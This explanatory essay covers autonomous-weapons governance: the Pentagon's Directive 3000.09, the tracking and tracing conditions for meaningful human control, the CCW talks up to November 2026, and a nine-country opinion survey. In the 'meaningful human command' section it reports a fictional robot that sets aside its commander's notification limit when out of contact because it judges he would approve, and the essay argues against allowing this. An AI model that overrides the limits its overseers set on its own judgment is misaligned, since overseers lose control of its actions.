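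Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review by then, or the Pentagon had kept the reviews secret. Human Rights Watch also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs the review, which matters because that person can avoid it by calling a weapon semi-autonomous.

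According to GlobalSpec's summary, the 2012 edition of the directive did not apply to unarmed robots or to munitions that an operator steers by wire. It also excluded software for attacking computer networks, and the directive still does. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed such software.

### What the directive asks of the people who use the weapon

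The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This is the directive's main provision on responsibility, as reproduced by the technology supplier Carahsoft in *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

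This sentence creates a duty for the general who authorises the weapon as well as the lieutenant who launches it, so neither can disclaim responsibility for the machine's choice of target. An army can discipline an officer who ignored a test report. But the sentence leaves open who is to blame if everyone took care and the weapon still killed a family, and it gives the survivors no right to compensation. It also depends on the armed forces to enforce it against their own people, which they declined to do after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

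### Meaningful human control and its two conditions

Article 36 wanted people to have meaningful control over each attack. The group later explained that an operator lacks such control if he presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without knowing what is happening at the target. In this respect the proposal was stricter than the Pentagon's, since a person could approve every strike and still lack meaningful control.

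Many definitions followed. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list the requirements these definitions share. Operators need training, clear information, and the means and time to intervene. The weapon must be predictable and well tested, and people must be accountable for it from design to retirement.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, instead derives two conditions for human control from a philosophical theory of what it means for people to control their own actions. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or hold a switch.

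One condition, which they call "tracking", is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, an officer may want to destroy a truck because it carries ammunition, but she would want to spare it if medics had unloaded the ammunition and filled the truck with wounded soldiers. A weapon tracks her reasons only if it would attack the truck when it held ammunition and hold fire when it held the wounded. Changing a fact that ought to matter, and seeing whether the weapon's behaviour changes, is a way to test this. The lieutenant's munition, which matches only the outline of a truck, would fail the test because it would attack in both cases.

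The condition depends on which reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so a commander's wish to kill villagers does not count simply because he controls the weapon. But people disagree about moral reasons, and an engineer cannot build a weapon to satisfy the condition until someone has decided whose reasons the weapon should follow.

The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. The condition is not met if an engineer knows the software's weaknesses but feels no responsibility for the attack, while the officer who accepts responsibility has never heard of those weaknesses.

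### One drone judged by both standards

The case of the captain whose aircraft killed seven farm workers shows how the standards differ. She had confined the aircraft to ten square kilometres for one hour, and its software misidentified the workers' irrigation pipes as mortar tubes.

Under the directive, the aircraft needed the senior review because it chose its own targets and attacked people. If it passed and stayed within its area and hour, and the captain read her instructions and chose the place carefully, the Pentagon could conclude that she had exercised an appropriate level of judgment. The deaths would mean the tests had missed something, and testers would have to look at farmland and pipes before the next launch.

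The aircraft did not meet the tracking condition over that farmland, so by that standard it was not under meaningful human control there. The captain had reasons to attack mortar crews and to spare farmers, but the software could not distinguish the facts those reasons depended on. The same aircraft might meet the condition over a valley that everyone except soldiers had left.

Tracing depends on what the captain knew. If a company report of the confusion with pipes had reached her, she would be the person the condition requires. If the report had reached only an engineer who did not know where the army would use the aircraft, there might be no such person.

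| Question about the aircraft | Directive 3000.09 | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| When does a person have to exercise judgment? | Before launch may be enough | At no fixed moment, but the aircraft must respond to people's reasons throughout the flight |
| What do the area and time limits achieve? | They keep the attack within what the captain intended | They help if they exclude situations that the software misreads |
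| What does the error with the pipes show? | A gap in the testing | A failure of control over this farmland |
| Who has to understand the weapon? | Operators must understand how to use it; reviewers must examine the tests | At least one person must understand its possible effects and know that she may have to answer for them |

Under either standard, much of the protection against mistaken attacks comes from the limits on area and time. Suppose that six groups of people carrying long objects cross each square kilometre every hour, and that the software has an independent 1 per cent chance of misidentifying each group as a mortar crew. In ten square kilometres, the aircraft will encounter about 60 groups in an hour. The chance that it attacks at least one by mistake is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. If the captain confines it to one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will encounter about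 one group, and the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

The smaller box also makes the aircraft less likely to find the mortar. To use a smaller box well, the captain has to know roughly where the mortar is before she launches, which brings her closer to choosing the target herself. Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" specifies the size of the box, so a rule that sets maximum areas and times for different kinds of place would constrain her more than either word.

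### If people must control it, why make it autonomous?

Hepworth and colleagues think that requiring human control defeats the purpose of autonomy. They call it paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then limit it so that a human can always supervise it. If the operator has to follow what the machine is doing and be able to step in, the machine can't act faster than she can. It also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

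Hepworth and colleagues propose the term "meaningful human command" instead. The philosopher Kate Devitt had introduced it in 2023 for a scheme in which people write instructions in advance about what a weapon may do in different situations, much as patients do for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice that has roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them decide how. Under their proposal, a robot would receive its mission in the same way, and the human commander would remain accountable for the result.

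Their example is a fictional robot that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the robot must notify him and make a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The robot's message to the commander does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because it calculates that this best serves the aim of saving the soldier. The commander approves when he hears about it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

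The robot relaxed its commander's limits when he could no longer reach it, because it judged that he would have agreed. Most people would be glad that it did, but the same reasoning would be alarming in a machine that carried a missile. An armed drone could leave its assigned area to pursue a target whenever the enemy jammed it. The American directive requires roughly the opposite, since a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must break off or ask. Waiting is also usually less harmful for a drone, which only misses a target, than for an ambulance, where someone may die.

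Mission command also relies on subordinates who can answer for their decisions, which machines cannot do. A lieutenant who departs from her orders can explain why, and a court can try her if she commits a crime. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, which many Western armies regard as a principle of mission command, does not apply to a machine. They hope that commanders can instead develop confidence in a robot whose behaviour engineers have tested and limited. That confidence may be enough to send the robot on a mission, but the robot cannot take a subordinate's share of the blame. A commander who gives it more freedom is therefore responsible for more, while knowing less about what it will do.

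The objection about speed and jamming is strong against definitions that require someone to supervise the weapon throughout, but much weaker against the tracking and tracing conditions. A drone with no radio could satisfy both if its designers had built it to respond to the right facts and the officer who launched it understood its weaknesses. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues want is compatible with that. The serious disagreement is over whether a machine may set aside a limit when it calculates that its commander would approve, and for weapons the case against allowing this is strong.

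### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, and people must retain responsibility for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control, and should not describe the technology as if it were human. The principles are a non-binding diplomatic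 agreement that people cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a machine, but they do not specify how much a person has to know or decide before an attack.

A group of government experts then worked on a draft text. Hepworth and colleagues report that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" was in 2012. That made the phrase easier for governments to accept, but a state could also launch the captain's aircraft over farmland and claim that the context called for no more control than she had.

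The draft bases accountability on the principle that states and individuals remain responsible under international law. This is useful against a government that tries to deny responsibility for what its weapon does, but it does little about the obstacles a prosecutor would face.

### Who opposes binding rules, and why

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules in 2026, according to Khaama Press, while around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon. These positions fit governments' reasons for wanting the weapons, but a government's interest in having them does not show that its arguments are wrong.

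In its military doctrine, the United States expects its rivals to automate and wars to move too fast for people, so a treaty could take away an advantage it thinks it will need. Russia, which flies drones where jamming cuts their links to operators, has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Israel has a small population and relies on automated defences against rockets. South Korea and Japan, which are short of young recruits, joined the United States in 2023 in proposing rules that largely restate existing law.

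In 2018 China said it supported a ban, but Hepworth and colleagues call its criteria for which weapons to ban technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few generals would want such a machine, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other leading supporters of a treaty have less to lose from one, because they are not among the main developers of these weapons. The weapons could still be used against their soldiers and civilians.

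Opponents of a treaty make four main arguments. One is that the law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. That is true, but the existing rules were not written for users who do not know what their weapon will attack, and lawyers disagree about what the rules require of them. A treaty could settle, for example, whether a user may launch such a weapon into a town.

The United States has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, and that a ban would prevent this. This is Arkin's claim, and no army has published the tests that would support it. If true, it would be a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The argument is weaker against these rules, which would let a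 ship keep its automatic gun.

Cheating would also be hard to detect, because inspectors would have to find a change in software. This is probably the best argument against relying on a treaty alone, and it suggests that states should have to keep records that investigators can examine after an attack. A treaty could still be useful, because states have banned other conduct that is hard to detect in advance, such as orders to take no prisoners.

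Finally, sceptics say that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only those who need it least. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines provides evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet production and trade fell sharply in the following years. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving because they feared Russia. A government may abandon rules it accepted in safer times if it believes its survival is at stake.

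### The compromise of November 2026

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approved a resolution calling on governments to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The Red Cross counted 163 states in support of the resolution, according to A News. Far fewer, roughly 100, support binding rules within a short time, according to Khaama Press.

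The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but did not get consensus. According to a Yeni Şafak report, the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that it chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate". The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

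Under the compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni expects them to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

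The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, the campaign Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", and the Brazilian ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. Their disappointment seems justified, because any state that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can refuse to adopt one in 2028, and meanwhile armies will acquire weapons that they will be reluctant to give up. The experts do have a task and a deadline, which is some progress after more than a decade of talks.

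Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did, or work through the General Assembly. Either route would produce clearer rules, but without the states most likely to use the weapons. The two-year mandate gives supporters a reason to wait, which may be partly why opponents could accept it.

### What people in nine countries accept

Campaigners hope that public opinion will push governments towards a treaty. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured how people feel about different military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units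 without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
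| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system came last in every country, but only the British average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale. People in the same countries agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone. Many people therefore seem to support the principle but be willing to accept a weapon that violates it.

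The wording may explain part of this. The question described a "defence system" that destroyed "enemy units", with no civilians nearby and no mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that more people would have objected on principle to an offensive weapon. Respondents may also have rated different things, since some could have pictured a gun shooting down missiles and others a drone hunting soldiers.

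The averages probably also overstate support, because they leave out people who could not judge, and people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" for all six, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Differences between countries are also only approximate because people in different places may use such scales differently.

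Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy hardly mattered for the six uses together, but it did lower support for the fully autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may reason as governments do and want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. The survey cannot show whether this is correct.

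The survey had no respondents in Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea, where the danger or the shortage of soldiers may change what people accept. It also had no question about who should answer for a mistake. Voters who tolerate an autonomous defence system in general might feel differently if they learned that no one would have to explain why it had killed their neighbours, should that happen.
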